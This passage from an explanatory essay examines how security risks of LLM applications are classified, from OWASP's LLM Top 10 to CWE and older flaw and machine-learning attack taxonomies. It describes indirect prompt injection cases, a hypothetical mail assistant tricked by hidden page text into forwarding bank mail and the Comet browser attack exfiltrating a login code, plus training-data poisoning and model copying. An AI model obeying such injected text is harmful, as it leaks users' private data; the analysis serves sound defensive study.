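# Building a taxonomy for a new technology: the case of LLM security risk lists

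## What a security risk list classifies

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since LLM chatbots reached the mass market in late 2022, companies have added LLMs to search engines, email programs and coding tools, and security practitioners have tried to list what can go wrong. The best-known list is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which names ten risks and has editions dated 2023, 2025 and 2026. Any such list is also a classification, because its writers decide which problems to group together, what to call each group, and which groups to leave out.

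OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers write free guides, standards and tools for software security. OWASP dates its launch to December 1, 2001 and its incorporation in the United States to April 2004. Its first Top 10, on web applications, came out in 2003. OWASP describes the web list as a "standard awareness document" representing a broad consensus on the most critical risks. Many organizations also use it as a security standard, but OWASP advises them to treat it as the bare minimum, because its entries are risks and testers cannot always test for those. For example, most forms of testing do not cover Insecure Design, an entry in the 2021 web list. To find out whether a company's security logging works, an assessor has to interview people and review how they handled past incidents. For checkable requirements, OWASP recommends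 a separate document, the Application Security Verification Standard.

OWASP (2023) used the same format for its LLM list, which it wrote for the developers, data scientists and security experts who build applications on language models.

### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the output. In a mail assistant, the developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions on what to do and avoid and is usually invisible to the user. The user types a request. The program then often retrieves documents, such as web pages, files or older messages, and adds their text for the model to use. It also gives the model a description of the available tools, which are ordinary functions like "search the mailbox" or "send a message". OWASP's 2023 list mostly calls these tools plugins.

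A model only returns output, so it cannot send a message by itself. The surrounding program shows that output on the screen or, if the text has the form of a tool call, runs the function with the values the model filled in. The program then adds the result to the text, and the model continues. People call an application an agent when it uses tools and carries out several steps by itself.

### One event and the words for it

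Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarize a web page. Someone has hidden an instruction on the page, in white text on a white background, for any assistant that reads it to find the user's latest messages from the bank and forward them to an outside address. The program fetches the page and adds its text to the system prompt and the user's request. The model returns a call to the mail tool, the program runs it and forwards the messages, and the user still gets a decent summary.

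A prompt injection is text that reaches a model and makes it act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. It is direct when the user types the text and indirect when the text arrives in a document. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind and already discussed mail assistants that could read a message containing instructions, look up personal data and send it out. OWASP's 2023 list includes two similar examples, a web page that makes an assistant delete the user's mail and an incoming message that makes a mail summarizer send spam.

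In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated a similar attack on a commercial product, Perplexity's Comet browser, in *Agentic Browser Security*. The user asked Comet's assistant only to summarize a Reddit page, but instructions hidden in a comment on the page led it to open the user's mail, read a one-time login code and post it where the attacker could see it. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but they report that Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days.

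Security has a separate word for each link in such an event.

| Term | Meaning | In the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone or something that could cause harm, with the way it might do so | A fraudster who wants bank correspondence and can put text on web pages |
| Attack technique | A method an attacker uses | Hiding instructions in a page that the assistant will read |
| Weakness | A type of flaw in design or code that an attack can use | Untrusted text and instructions reach the model with no firm boundary between them |
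| Vulnerability | One particular instance of a weakness in one particular product | This assistant, in this version, passes page text to a model that can call the "send" function |
| Control | A safeguard; its absence is a missing control | The assistant never asks the user before it sends |
| Impact | The harm that results | A stranger has the user's private mail |
| Incident | A recorded event in which something went wrong, or in which somebody showed that it could | The report that the company's security team writes the next morning |
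| Risk | The likelihood of harm combined with its size | How probable such an attack on this mailbox is, and how much the contents matter |

Any row could be a correct category for this event. A fraud investigator would file it under the people who steal bank data, an attack researcher under indirect prompt injection, and a software architect under the failure to keep instructions apart from untrusted text. The vendor would open a ticket against one version of one product. An auditor would write "no confirmation before sending", and a privacy officer would write "disclosure of personal data". An incident database would list the event by number and date, and an insurer would record an expected loss. In the 2023 list alone, the case fits at least three entries: Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, and Excessive Agency, which is OWASP's name for giving an application more functions,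 permissions or autonomy than it needs.

Practitioners use these words less neatly than a table suggests. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than twenty wordings of the definition of *threat* from the agency's publications. One of them defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which most people would call part of a risk. When OWASP described how it made the 2023 list, it called the proposals both "potential vulnerabilities" and "threats" in the same sentence.

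The line between weakness and vulnerability is firmer, largely because MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, keeps them in separate catalogs. It lists types of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), particular exploitable instances in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and attack patterns in a third catalog, CAPEC. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as the resulting flaw that somebody can exploit. Many assistants may share the weakness in the mail example, but only those in which the text of a web page can trigger a harmful action have the vulnerability.

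ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US agency for health emergencies, quotes a NIST definition of "incident" that covers "actual or potential jeopardy" to a system or its information. The Comet demonstration may well count under that definition, although nobody outside the test lost any mail.

Risk, unlike the other terms, is a quantity. NIST combines the impact of a threat with the likelihood that it occurs. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Application Security Risks* (2017) describes a risk as a path through an application, in which an attacker takes some route to a weakness and causes technical damage that harms the business. For the 2017 web list, OWASP scored how easy each weakness is to exploit, how widespread it is and how easy it is to detect, each from 1 to 3, then multiplied the mean by a score for technical impact, also from 1 to 3. Injection, the top entry, got 3, 2 and 3 with an impact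 of 3, so its score in OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) is (3 + 2 + 3)/3 × 3 = 8.0. OWASP gave no general score for the attacker or the business impact because both depend on the organization. The same publishing software may hold public notices in one organization and health records in another. Likewise, a mail assistant has the same weakness whether it is connected to an empty test mailbox or a lawyer's mailbox, but there is almost no risk with the test mailbox.

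### Taxonomies, catalogs and ranked lists

A taxonomy is a classification with stated rules for deciding where each case belongs. Greshake and colleagues built a small one for indirect prompt injection, with the stated rule that attacks are sorted by threat rather than technique. Their headings are information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Stolen bank mail, for example, goes under information gathering, whichever technique was used to steal it. Long before language models, computer scientists had worked out formal criteria for such schemes, including that categories should not overlap.

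A catalog is a collection of named items that, unlike those in a taxonomy, need not follow one sorting rule. It works if two people can use the same name or number for the same thing. CWE has features of both. MITRE arranges its weaknesses in levels, as a taxonomy does, from very abstract "pillars" down to variants specific to one programming language or technology. But CWE also contains "categories", and MITRE explicitly states in its glossary that these are not weaknesses but structural items that help people find weaknesses with something in common.

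A ranked list puts items in order of importance and stops at a round number. The order depends heavily on how the items are grouped. MITRE's *2025 Key Insights* (2025), on the yearly ranking of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, gives an example. MITRE counted 219 recorded vulnerabilities under CWE-269, improper privilege management, by including only those mapped directly to that entry. The count for the same software would have been 633 if MITRE had also included all the narrower types beneath the entry.

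OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) folds 248 of the 968 weakness types in MITRE's dictionary, CWE, into ten categories of 5 to 40 each. It concedes that ten categories without some overlap are "basically impossible". MITRE includes this web Top 10 in CWE as a "view", an optional way to select and group the dictionary's entries. The LLM Top 10 is also a ranked list. OWASP added notes in 2023 to distinguish some neighboring entries, but no general rule places the mail theft under one heading only.

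### Why a new technology is hard to sort

Part of the trouble is that the product changes between editions. In 2023 OWASP gave plugins their own entry because chatbots used them to reach other systems. Two years later, Comet's assistant could use the whole browser to act on any site where the user had logged in. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* links the changes in the 2026 edition to the growing use of agents and of retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of fetching documents for a model to read. A category named after a component becomes outdated when the component does. New dangers can also appear when the code stays the same. OWASP warned readers of its 2010 web list that an unchanged application may already be vulnerable to something nobody had thought of before. Greshake and colleagues classified by threat so that their scheme would outlast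 improvements in techniques and models. It probably will, since fraud will persist, but a developer can't tell from the heading "fraud" what to repair.

Sorting also requires cases, and a new technology has few. Until cases accumulate, experts base the categories on what they can imagine, and nobody can check whether two categories cover the same events or whether one covers none. ReversingLabs quotes Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project behind the LLM list, as saying that the 2026 edition was the first in three years with enough incident data to influence the decision.

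Even plentiful data would not settle everything. Contributors supplied results from more than 2.8 million applications for the 2025 web list, but OWASP filled only eight of the ten places from the data and left two to a survey of practitioners. It did so because researchers need time to find a new weakness and develop a test for it, and the test then takes weeks to years to reach the tools that run on many applications. Software supply chain failures had the fewest occurrences in the 2025 data and the highest average scores for exploitability and impact, and OWASP attributes the low count to the difficulty of testing. A low count may therefore mean that a problem is rare or that it is badly measured. The same doubt applies to prompt injection, which leads the 2026 LLM list even though few cases are on record, according to the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest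 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Language models pose a further difficulty because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains this by contrast with SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a web form pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. The fix is a parameterized query, in which the programmer sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats that text as a command. Both the flaw and the fix are in the code that builds the query, where a reviewer or a scanner can find them, so SQL injection is easy to list as a numbered entry in a catalog.

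An LLM does not separate instructions from data in this way. The application joins the system prompt, the request and the web page into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. In the mail assistant, the line of code that exposes the model to attack is the one that adds the page to the prompt, and the assistant needs that line to summarize the page. Developers can mark untrusted text, and model makers can train a model to give instructions priority over text in the data that resembles them. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but doubts that they will ever stop prompt injection as parameterized queries stop SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf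 when they lack those privileges themselves. If the model will always be confusable, the designer needs to limit what it can do.

The fault can fairly be located in the model, but the developer of a mail assistant usually cannot repair the model. A scheme that filed every such case under "the model does not separate instructions from data" would also put a slanted summary and a stolen mailbox in the same enormous category.

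Attacks also combine weaknesses, and MITRE's glossary has terms for two ways this happens. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next, as when a number grows too large for its storage and the program, now using the wrong size, later writes past the end of a block of memory. In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at once, and removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The mail theft looks more like a composite. For its own version of the attack, in which a message makes a summarizer send spam, OWASP gave three repairs in 2023, any of which would have prevented the damage: a mail tool that can only read, a connection to the mail service with read-only permission, or a rule that the user reviews every draft and presses "send". Each repair implies a different but true account of what was wrong: too much functionality, too much permission or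 too much autonomy.

Comet had just as many places to intervene. Chaikin and Sahib proposed that the browser separate the user's request from page content, independently check the model's planned actions against that request, require the user to confirm sensitive steps, and keep its agent mode apart from ordinary browsing. They retested Perplexity's first fix a day later and found it incomplete. A second round of testing in August suggested that the vulnerability was closed, but after publication they found that it was not fully closed. Anyone who has to file the attack under a single heading must choose one link in the chain, and the facts don't determine which.

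How people group security cases tends to depend on their job. Developers want cases grouped by repair, which is why the 2025 web list names root causes such as misconfiguration, rather than symptoms such as exposed data, wherever possible. Attackers and the testers hired to imitate them group cases by technique, because the same hidden sentence that fools a mail assistant can also get a job applicant past software that screens résumés. A manager with a budget wants to know the likelihood and cost of an incident, and may not care whether an email leaked through an injection or a mistyped address. A regulator will ask what kind of data was involved and who had the duty to protect it. OWASP (2026) offers the current LLM list to developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers, and maps its entries to frameworks from NIST and MITRE so that readers who need a different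 grouping can find one there.

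## Lessons from taxonomies of software flaws

Researchers had the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they tried to classify flaws in operating systems. An operating system manages a computer's memory, files and processor, and on the large machines of that decade it also had to keep many users out of one another's data.

### Flaws in operating systems

The RISOS project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory examined three operating systems, two of them common in the US government. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) sorted the flaws into seven classes: incomplete parameter validation, inconsistent parameter validation, implicit sharing of confidential data, inadequate serialization, inadequate identification or authorization, violable limits, and exploitable logic errors.

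A parameter is a value that a program passes along with a request, such as a memory address. In one attack from the report, a user's program loads an instruction into a register, a small store inside the processor. The instruction jumps back into the user's own code. The program then makes an ordinary request, and the operating system saves the register in its protected memory. In the next request, the program passes the address of the saved instruction as if it were the address of a system routine. The operating system checks and approves the parameters, then jumps to that address, and the user's code runs with full control of the machine. Inconsistent validation is a milder flaw. For example, if the routine that grants access to a file accepts a user name with a blank in it, but the routines that change or delete permissions reject blanks, the owner can share the file but never take the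 permission back.

Abbott and colleagues also listed a "confused-deputy" routine under incomplete validation. Such a routine checks a user's parameters when the user calls it directly but not when another routine passes them on. Nearly fifty years later, David C used the same term for language models.

The seven classes covered only the flaw, which is one part of a breach. Abbott and colleagues also wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence to describe any breach, in which a certain class of user gains access to a certain class of resource through a certain class of flaw, then exploits that resource by some method to some end. In their example, an applications user reaches information through an operating-system flaw and "scavenges" it, searching what other users have left behind, in order to read or copy data. They compared an unnoticed flaw to unavailable potential energy, which becomes available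 when somebody learns of the flaw and kinetic when that person uses it.

A second project, at the University of Southern California, aimed at automation. Bisbey and Hollingworth (1978), in *Protection Analysis*, wanted techniques that a machine could use to detect vulnerabilities in existing systems. According to Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, the team recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems, started with ten categories and reorganized them into four:

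- domain errors, in which the boundaries between protected areas leak
- validation errors, in which a program fails to check what it receives
- naming errors, such as two names for one object
- serialization errors, in which something interrupts steps that should run as one

The team hoped that anyone, with or without knowledge of security, could search a system for formal patterns of error. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a later taxonomy of coding errors, attributes the failure to the procedure for turning defects into patterns, which was not comprehensive enough to automate properly. The team never published its database, which no longer exists. Later researchers had four categories but not most of the cases behind them, so they could not check how well the categories fit those cases.

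Landwehr and colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, documented 50 flaws in an appendix because "an unpopulated taxonomy teaches us little." They recorded how each flaw arose, when it entered the system, and where in the system it was, rather than looking for one best set of classes. Of the 50 flaws, 32 were accidental, 10 were malicious, and 8 came from deliberate choices by people who meant no harm. Twenty-two dated from the requirements or design, 15 from the source code, and the rest from later stages. Thirty-five were in the operating system.

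One of the 50 flaws is in a compiler that Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler translates programmers' source code into object code that the machine runs. Thompson's would add a secret entrance to the Unix password check and insert the code for doing so into future versions of the compiler. Landwehr and colleagues classified the flaw by type, time of introduction and location, so an analyst can look it up by any of the three. They recorded it as a self-replicating Trojan horse, with trapdoor as a secondary category, introduced in object code and located in support software without special privileges.

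The axes were meant to help organizations decide how to prevent flaws. If most flaws are accidents, an organization should spend more on code review and testing. If the worst ones are deliberate, it may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers. Landwehr and colleagues therefore argued that a taxonomy is never neutral, because it contains a theory of its subject, and that its makers should build it around the questions they want to answer.

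*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* aims for categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out, but acknowledges that this was often infeasible at the finer levels. Failure to check a user's identity could have gone under validation errors, but it has its own category because there were so many cases. What counts as a flaw also depends on the setting. Software that lets users install their own programs seems unsafe in air traffic control but normal on a personal computer. The cases were chosen for variety and were mostly old, so the counts do not estimate how common each kind of flaw is.

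*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats a sharper objection, which it credits to John Howard of Sandia National Laboratories, that the flaw is the defect that lies behind a virus, not the virus itself. The definition used by Landwehr and colleagues partly answers this, because it counts as a flaw any part of a program that can make the system violate its security requirements, including parts added deliberately. But nine of their 50 cases are Trojan horses or viruses, and the scheme puts these on the same axis as missing checks, so it mixes attackers' code with developers' oversights.

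### One flaw in several classes

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) took their standard from biology, where every animal of a species goes into the same groups at every level of the hierarchy, so the classification identifies the species uniquely. Taxonomies of security flaws don't meet this standard because a flaw's class changes with the classifier's viewpoint and the level of abstraction.

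The Unix terminal program xterm once ran with full system privileges and wrote a log to any file its user named. It checked that the user was allowed to write to the file, then opened it. Between those two steps, the user could replace the file with a link of the same name to the system's password file. xterm would then follow the link and write to a file that the user had no right to change.

To the programmer, this is a serialization error in the four-part scheme of Protection Analysis, because checking the file and opening it should have been a single step that nothing could interrupt. To a person studying what the attacker did, it is a naming error, because one file had two names. At a higher level of abstraction, it is a validation error, because the program accepted a file name from a user without making sure that the user could write to that file.

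Landwehr and colleagues put serialization and aliasing (the use of two names for one object) in one class, which settles part of the dispute. But how the flaw is classified on their other axes depends on what we blame. If we blame the program, the flaw belongs to the source code of a privileged utility. If we blame the operating system for offering checking and opening only as separate operations, the flaw belongs to the design of file management. All of these answers are correct, as they were for the mail theft.

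Bishop later tried to avoid such disagreements by describing vulnerabilities in finer detail. *Vulnerabilities Analysis* breaks each one into small parts called "primitive conditions". For the log file, one condition might be that the program checks a name and uses it at different moments, and another that an untrusted user can change what the name refers to in between. Bishop hypothesizes that analysts can find vulnerabilities by looking for such conditions, and can prevent even unknown vulnerabilities by stopping the conditions from holding. This suits engineers better than managers, because it produces a long list of conditions rather than a short list of problems.

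### Six criteria and a chain of seven links

By the late 1990s, organizations were describing security incidents in different terms, so nobody could combine their records. This was a practical problem for the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that had handled Internet security incidents since 1988. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) drew on a textbook by Edward Amoroso to list six properties of a satisfactory taxonomy, and they evaluated earlier schemes against them.

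| Criterion | Meaning | A failure they found |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | Categories do not overlap | A list has both "virus" and "logic bomb", but a virus may contain a logic bomb |
| Exhaustive | Together the categories cover every case | Landwehr and colleagues needed several classes named "other" |
| Unambiguous | The categories are clear and precise | "Computer virus" had no accepted definition |
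| Repeatable | Different people classify a case the same way | Real attackers combine methods, so one attack fits several headings |
| Accepted | The categories are logical and intuitive enough to win general approval | Eight types of misuse drawn from real cases were hard to remember |
| Useful | The categories give insight into the field | "Corruption, leakage and denial" covers many attacks but explains little about them |

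The criteria conflict with one another. Three broad results are easy to distinguish but not very informative, while a longer list drawn from real cases may fit the evidence and still look arbitrary. Howard and Longstaff accepted that any taxonomy only approximates reality and will fall short somewhere. They were more critical of plain lists of terms, which they thought generally fail all six tests. A top ten is a list of broader categories, which they thought had most of the same problems.

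Their own scheme describes an incident as a chain. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target, and gets an unauthorized result that serves an objective. The action and target together make an event. An attack runs from the tool to the result, and an incident adds the attackers and their objectives and may include many attacks. Each link has a short list of choices, 45 in all. The theft of bank mail through a hidden instruction on a web page, for instance, would look like this:

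| Link | Choices in the 1998 scheme | The mail theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 7, including spies, vandals and professional criminals | Professional criminal |
| Tool | 8, including user commands, scripts and toolkits | Unclear |
| Vulnerability | Design, implementation or configuration | Design |
| Action | 11, including probe, spoof, read and copy | Copy |
| Target | 7, including accounts, data and networks | Data |
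| Unauthorized result | 5, including disclosure of information and denial of service | Disclosure of information |
| Objective | 4, including financial and political gain | Financial gain |

Six of the links still fit well after almost three decades. "Design" fits especially well, because Howard and Longstaff reserved it for vulnerabilities that remain even when programmers implement the design perfectly. The tool is harder to classify, because a hidden sentence resembles both a script, since a program acts on it, and what they called information exchange, which includes talking people into giving something away. They considered their list of tools exhaustive at the time, which was reasonable because no program in 1998 followed instructions in a paragraph of English on a web page.

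Howard and Longstaff dealt with overlap between their categories of tool by always recording the most sophisticated category involved in an attack. One attack may involve three categories, because a toolkit contains scripts and somebody has to start a script with a command. The rule made the categories exclusive "in practice". Any list with overlapping entries could use a similar tie-break, though the choice would be somewhat arbitrary.

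The chain also shows defenders where to intervene, since an attacker must complete every link to reach the objective. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, had used an earlier taxonomy to classify 4,299 incidents reported to CERT from 1989 through 1995, in a field where knowledge had been mostly anecdotal. Howard and Longstaff based the 1998 categories primarily on theory and refined them using their experience with the CERT records. They struggled with missing information, because an analyst may see a login attempt without learning whether it worked or what the attacker wanted.

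### The Common Weakness Enumeration

Another answer was to name flaws without classifying them. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, the proposal behind MITRE's CVE catalog, called for a public list independent of the "multiple perspectives" from which people define a vulnerability. Two analysts who disagree about the class of the log-file flaw can still use the same number for it.

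Numbering individual vulnerabilities does not help a programmer avoid a whole type of mistake, so the types needed names too. Robert Martin, Steven Christey and Joe Jarzombek argued for this in "The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration", a paper in workshop proceedings published by NIST. The result was the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE lists among its sources the taxonomy by Landwehr and colleagues and a 1995 paper in which Bishop returned to Protection Analysis to see how it could improve existing systems. CWE has kept growing and now includes entries written for AI.

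Two CWE entries about exposed data are at different levels of the taxonomy. CWE-201 covers any code that sends someone data containing sensitive information they should not have. CWE-219 is narrower and covers files with sensitive data in the web root, the folder from which a web server serves pages. MITRE classifies CWE-219 as a variant and describes variants by three to five dimensions, such as behavior, technology, programming language and the resource affected.

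The views arrange these entries differently for different readers. In the view that MITRE built for a draft of OWASP's 2025 web list, CWE-201 and CWE-219 are both under Broken Access Control. Another view, for researchers, arranges weaknesses by abstract behavior, and there CWE-201 is a kind of information exposure. The entry's number and definition are the same in both views. MITRE thus gave up on the single correct place that Bishop and Bailey had asked for, but each weakness still has one correct name, which people need when they compare findings.

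A name only helps if people apply it to the same things, and *Towards a "Periodic Table" of Bugs* argues that many CWE definitions are too loose for that. CWE-307, for example, covers the failure to stop "multiple" failed logins within a "short" time, and neither word has a precise meaning. A bank that locks an account after three wrong passwords and a forum that allows fifty would use CWE-307 to mean different things. The paper redefines it as a set of weaknesses, one for each institution's own limits.

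MITRE also uses CWE to rank weaknesses. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a ranking calculated from 39,080 vulnerability records published between June 2024 and June 2025, each traced to the weakness that caused it. The organizations that assign CVE numbers could review the data before the final count. This method can rank only problems that people file records for, and a company's failure to log a break-in seldom gets a CVE number.

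### The web Top 10 and its root-cause rule

OWASP's web list began in 2003 with its writers' opinions, and over eight editions it came to use data and then rules as well. The flaws it covers changed less. Jeff Williams, one of the list's originators, says in Avast's *Here are OWASP's top 10 vulnerabilities in 2021* that "not much has changed in terms of the actual exploits over the years". Many of the early items remain in later editions under different labels, so much of what changed was how the list presented the flaws.

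The amount of evidence grew quickly. OWASP analyzed about 30 types of weakness for the 2017 edition, almost 400 for 2021 and 589 for 2025. Henriquez (2021) reported that companies such as Veracode and HackerOne donated data on more than 500,000 applications for the 2021 edition. OWASP filled some of that edition's ten places from data and the rest from a survey, as it would again in 2025, and described the result as "more data-driven than ever but not blindly data-driven" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP Top 10 2021*). The LLM list would try a similar mixture in 2026, combining an expert vote with recorded incidents.

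With more types of weakness to group, OWASP decided to name categories in the 2021 edition after root causes. Its director, Andrew van der Stock, told IBM in an interview that the change came from a two-day open session in 2017. He explained that exposed data can have many root causes, yet people tend to focus on the symptom. OWASP's *A02:2021* (2021) renamed Sensitive Data Exposure as Cryptographic Failures because the old name described "a broad symptom rather than a root cause". The renamed category covered 29 CWE entries, and testers had found 233,788 occurrences of them.

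In *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader endorses the rule as more useful to developers, and a developer can replace a weak encryption algorithm but not repair "exposure". But the renaming narrowed the subject. Many leaks involve no cryptography, and the 2025 view puts CWE-201 and CWE-219, which both concern exposed sensitive information, under Broken Access Control. A privacy officer who knows only that customer records leaked now has to check several categories.

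Old categories also become part of the evidence for new ones. OWASP's 2007 list included a category called Insecure Communications, which MITRE copied into CWE as CWE-720. Fourteen years after that list, OWASP included CWE-720 among the entries it mapped to another category, Cryptographic Failures.

The rule also doesn't decide how wide a category should be. For 2025, OWASP spent several months grouping weaknesses and reports that it could have continued for months more. It capped each category at 40 CWE entries. Broken Access Control reached the cap and also absorbed another category, server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Broken Access Control kept its first place through this expansion. Bader sees that as a sign that the community correctly identified a persistent problem, which may be right, but the category's wider scope could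 also help explain its rank.

OWASP had good reasons to prefer wide categories to ten single CWE entries. Several entries may describe the same common vulnerability, and different testers choose different ones, so classification by single entry is not repeatable, in Howard and Longstaff's terms. A wide category hides the disagreement by collecting all the likely choices under one heading. Some entries also apply only to certain programming languages, so a list of ten entries would have been partly irrelevant to many readers.

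OWASP measured prevalence as the share of applications that had a given weakness at least once. It ignored how often the weakness appeared in each application, because an automated tool may report 4,000 instances of something that a human tester writes down once. Prevalence alone does not determine the ranking. On average, 3.73 percent of tested applications had a weakness from Broken Access Control, which ranks first, and 3.80 percent had one from Cryptographic Failures, which ranks fourth. OWASP also still scores exploitability and technical impact, now by averaging severity scores from published CVE records.

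The survey for the 2025 edition had 221 respondents, according to Kapernikov, while the data covered millions of applications. But OWASP expects failures of security logging and alerting to "always" be underrepresented in test data, however many applications contributors send, and survey respondents again put these failures on the list.

Invicti, a security vendor, considers Injection the only symptom left in the 2025 edition because so many different faults lead to it. Injection could equally be called a cause. SQL injection explains the theft to the owner of a stolen database, but to the programmer it is the result of pasting a visitor's text into a query. Whether something is a symptom or a cause depends on the classifier's point of view, as Bishop and Bailey found with classes of flaws. Even so, the rule gave editors of the web list a reason to reject a name. In 2023, two years after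 OWASP retired the name Sensitive Data Exposure from the web list, its volunteers put a similar one, Sensitive Information Disclosure, on the list for language models.

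## Classifying attacks on machine learning before chatbots

When OWASP's volunteers wrote their first LLM list in 2023, computer scientists had been classifying attacks on machine learning for at least 17 years. A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples, called training data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most of the programs in this research were classifiers, such as spam filters, which sort inputs into categories.

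### Three axes for attacks on a learner

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley, 2006) classified attacks along three axes. Its running example was a program that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or an intrusion.

- Influence: a causative attack changes what the program learns by way of its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and probes or analyzes the program.
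- Security violation: in an integrity attack, the program takes an intrusion for normal traffic. In an availability attack, it makes so many errors of both kinds that nobody can use it.
- Specificity: an attack may be targeted at one particular input or indiscriminate, as when any undetected intrusion will do. This axis is a continuum.

They analyzed one poisoning attack, which corrupts the training data, in mathematical detail. Suppose a detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of past traffic and accepts everything inside it. It periodically retrains on the traffic it has accepted. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden packet through sends traffic that falls at the edge of the sphere, on the side nearest the packet. The detector accepts this traffic and includes it in the average, which moves the sphere toward the packet. After enough rounds of retraining, the sphere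 contains the packet.

If the attacker supplies all the data, moving the sphere by D radii in T rounds takes at least ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1) points. By this formula, moving it three radii in four rounds takes 27 points, best sent in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18, because points sent early make the average harder to move later. An attacker who sends one point per round needs only 11. If the detector starts with 100 honest points, however, the attacker needs at least 1,900.

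Barreno and colleagues chose a naive detector so that they could solve the problem exactly, and their numbers do not carry over to real products. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that people used. An attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make it useless. A more focused version stopped a victim from receiving specific messages.

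An evasion attack gets a malicious input past a trained model. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives the example of an attacker who crafts a malicious PDF to evade an existing malware detector.

| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the sphere until it contains one chosen packet | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
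| Making a spam filter useless with poisoned mail | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Training the filter to block one expected message | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
| Crafting a PDF that a malware detector accepts | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted, if only this PDF will do |

Each attack has a position on every axis, so the same attack can be classed under both "poisoning" and "integrity". But the scheme covers only attacks on the learning program. Barreno and colleagues reserved the word "attack" for these and used "intrusion" for anything aimed at a computer system. The theft of bank mail through a hidden instruction is both, because the attacker uses the model to reach the mailbox.

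The kinds of violation also assume a classifier, but a mail assistant that forwards private messages has not misclassified anything. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes an extended version with a privacy category, in which an attacker obtains confidential information from the classifier. This category is closer to the mail assistant's case but does not fit exactly, because the bank's messages were in the mailbox and the model had never learned them.

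### Deliberate and accidental failures

By 2019, researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine learning, and practitioners could not keep up. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint document from Microsoft and Harvard, lists 17 kinds of failure in two tables. Eleven are intentional and six are unintentional, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its designer rewarded it only for moving a box.

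This division depends on the cause, so the same malfunction can appear in both tables. Noise that makes a healthy patient's X-ray look abnormal is a "perturbation attack" if someone added it deliberately and a "common corruption" if it came from the equipment. Although the difference matters legally, an engineer may well want to fix both in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues wrote for lawyers, policymakers, developers, and security incident responders. For each of the 11 intentional failures, they recorded whether the attacker exceeds any technical permission. In seven, the attacker does not. For example, someone who copies a model by sending it many queries uses it just as a paying customer would. In one experiment, it took 1,150 queries and ten minutes to recover a model that rated people's credit risk.

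The 11 intentional failures are of different kinds. Most are techniques, but "adversarial example in physical domain" is distinguished by where the attack happens and "malicious ML provider" by who carries it out. "Exploit software dependencies" covers ordinary bugs in the surrounding code, which the attacker exploits without touching the learning algorithm. The document calls the 11 items failure modes in its title, attacks in its table and vulnerabilities in its instructions to engineers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) recommends treating them as candidates for new entries in CWE.

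Microsoft used the list even though it mixed different kinds of items. The company required engineers who built machine-learning systems to work through a threat model before release, and gave its incident responders a standard process for classifying what they found. The mixture apparently did not cause problems, perhaps because a checklist only has to remind people what to check.

One item, "reprogramming", resembles prompt injection. An attacker uses a crafted query to make a system do a task that its creator never intended. In the published demonstration, researchers made an image-recognition network count squares. They also imagined an attacker who uses a photo service's image classifier to solve the picture puzzles that keep automated programs from opening accounts.

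### Interviews and a matrix of techniques

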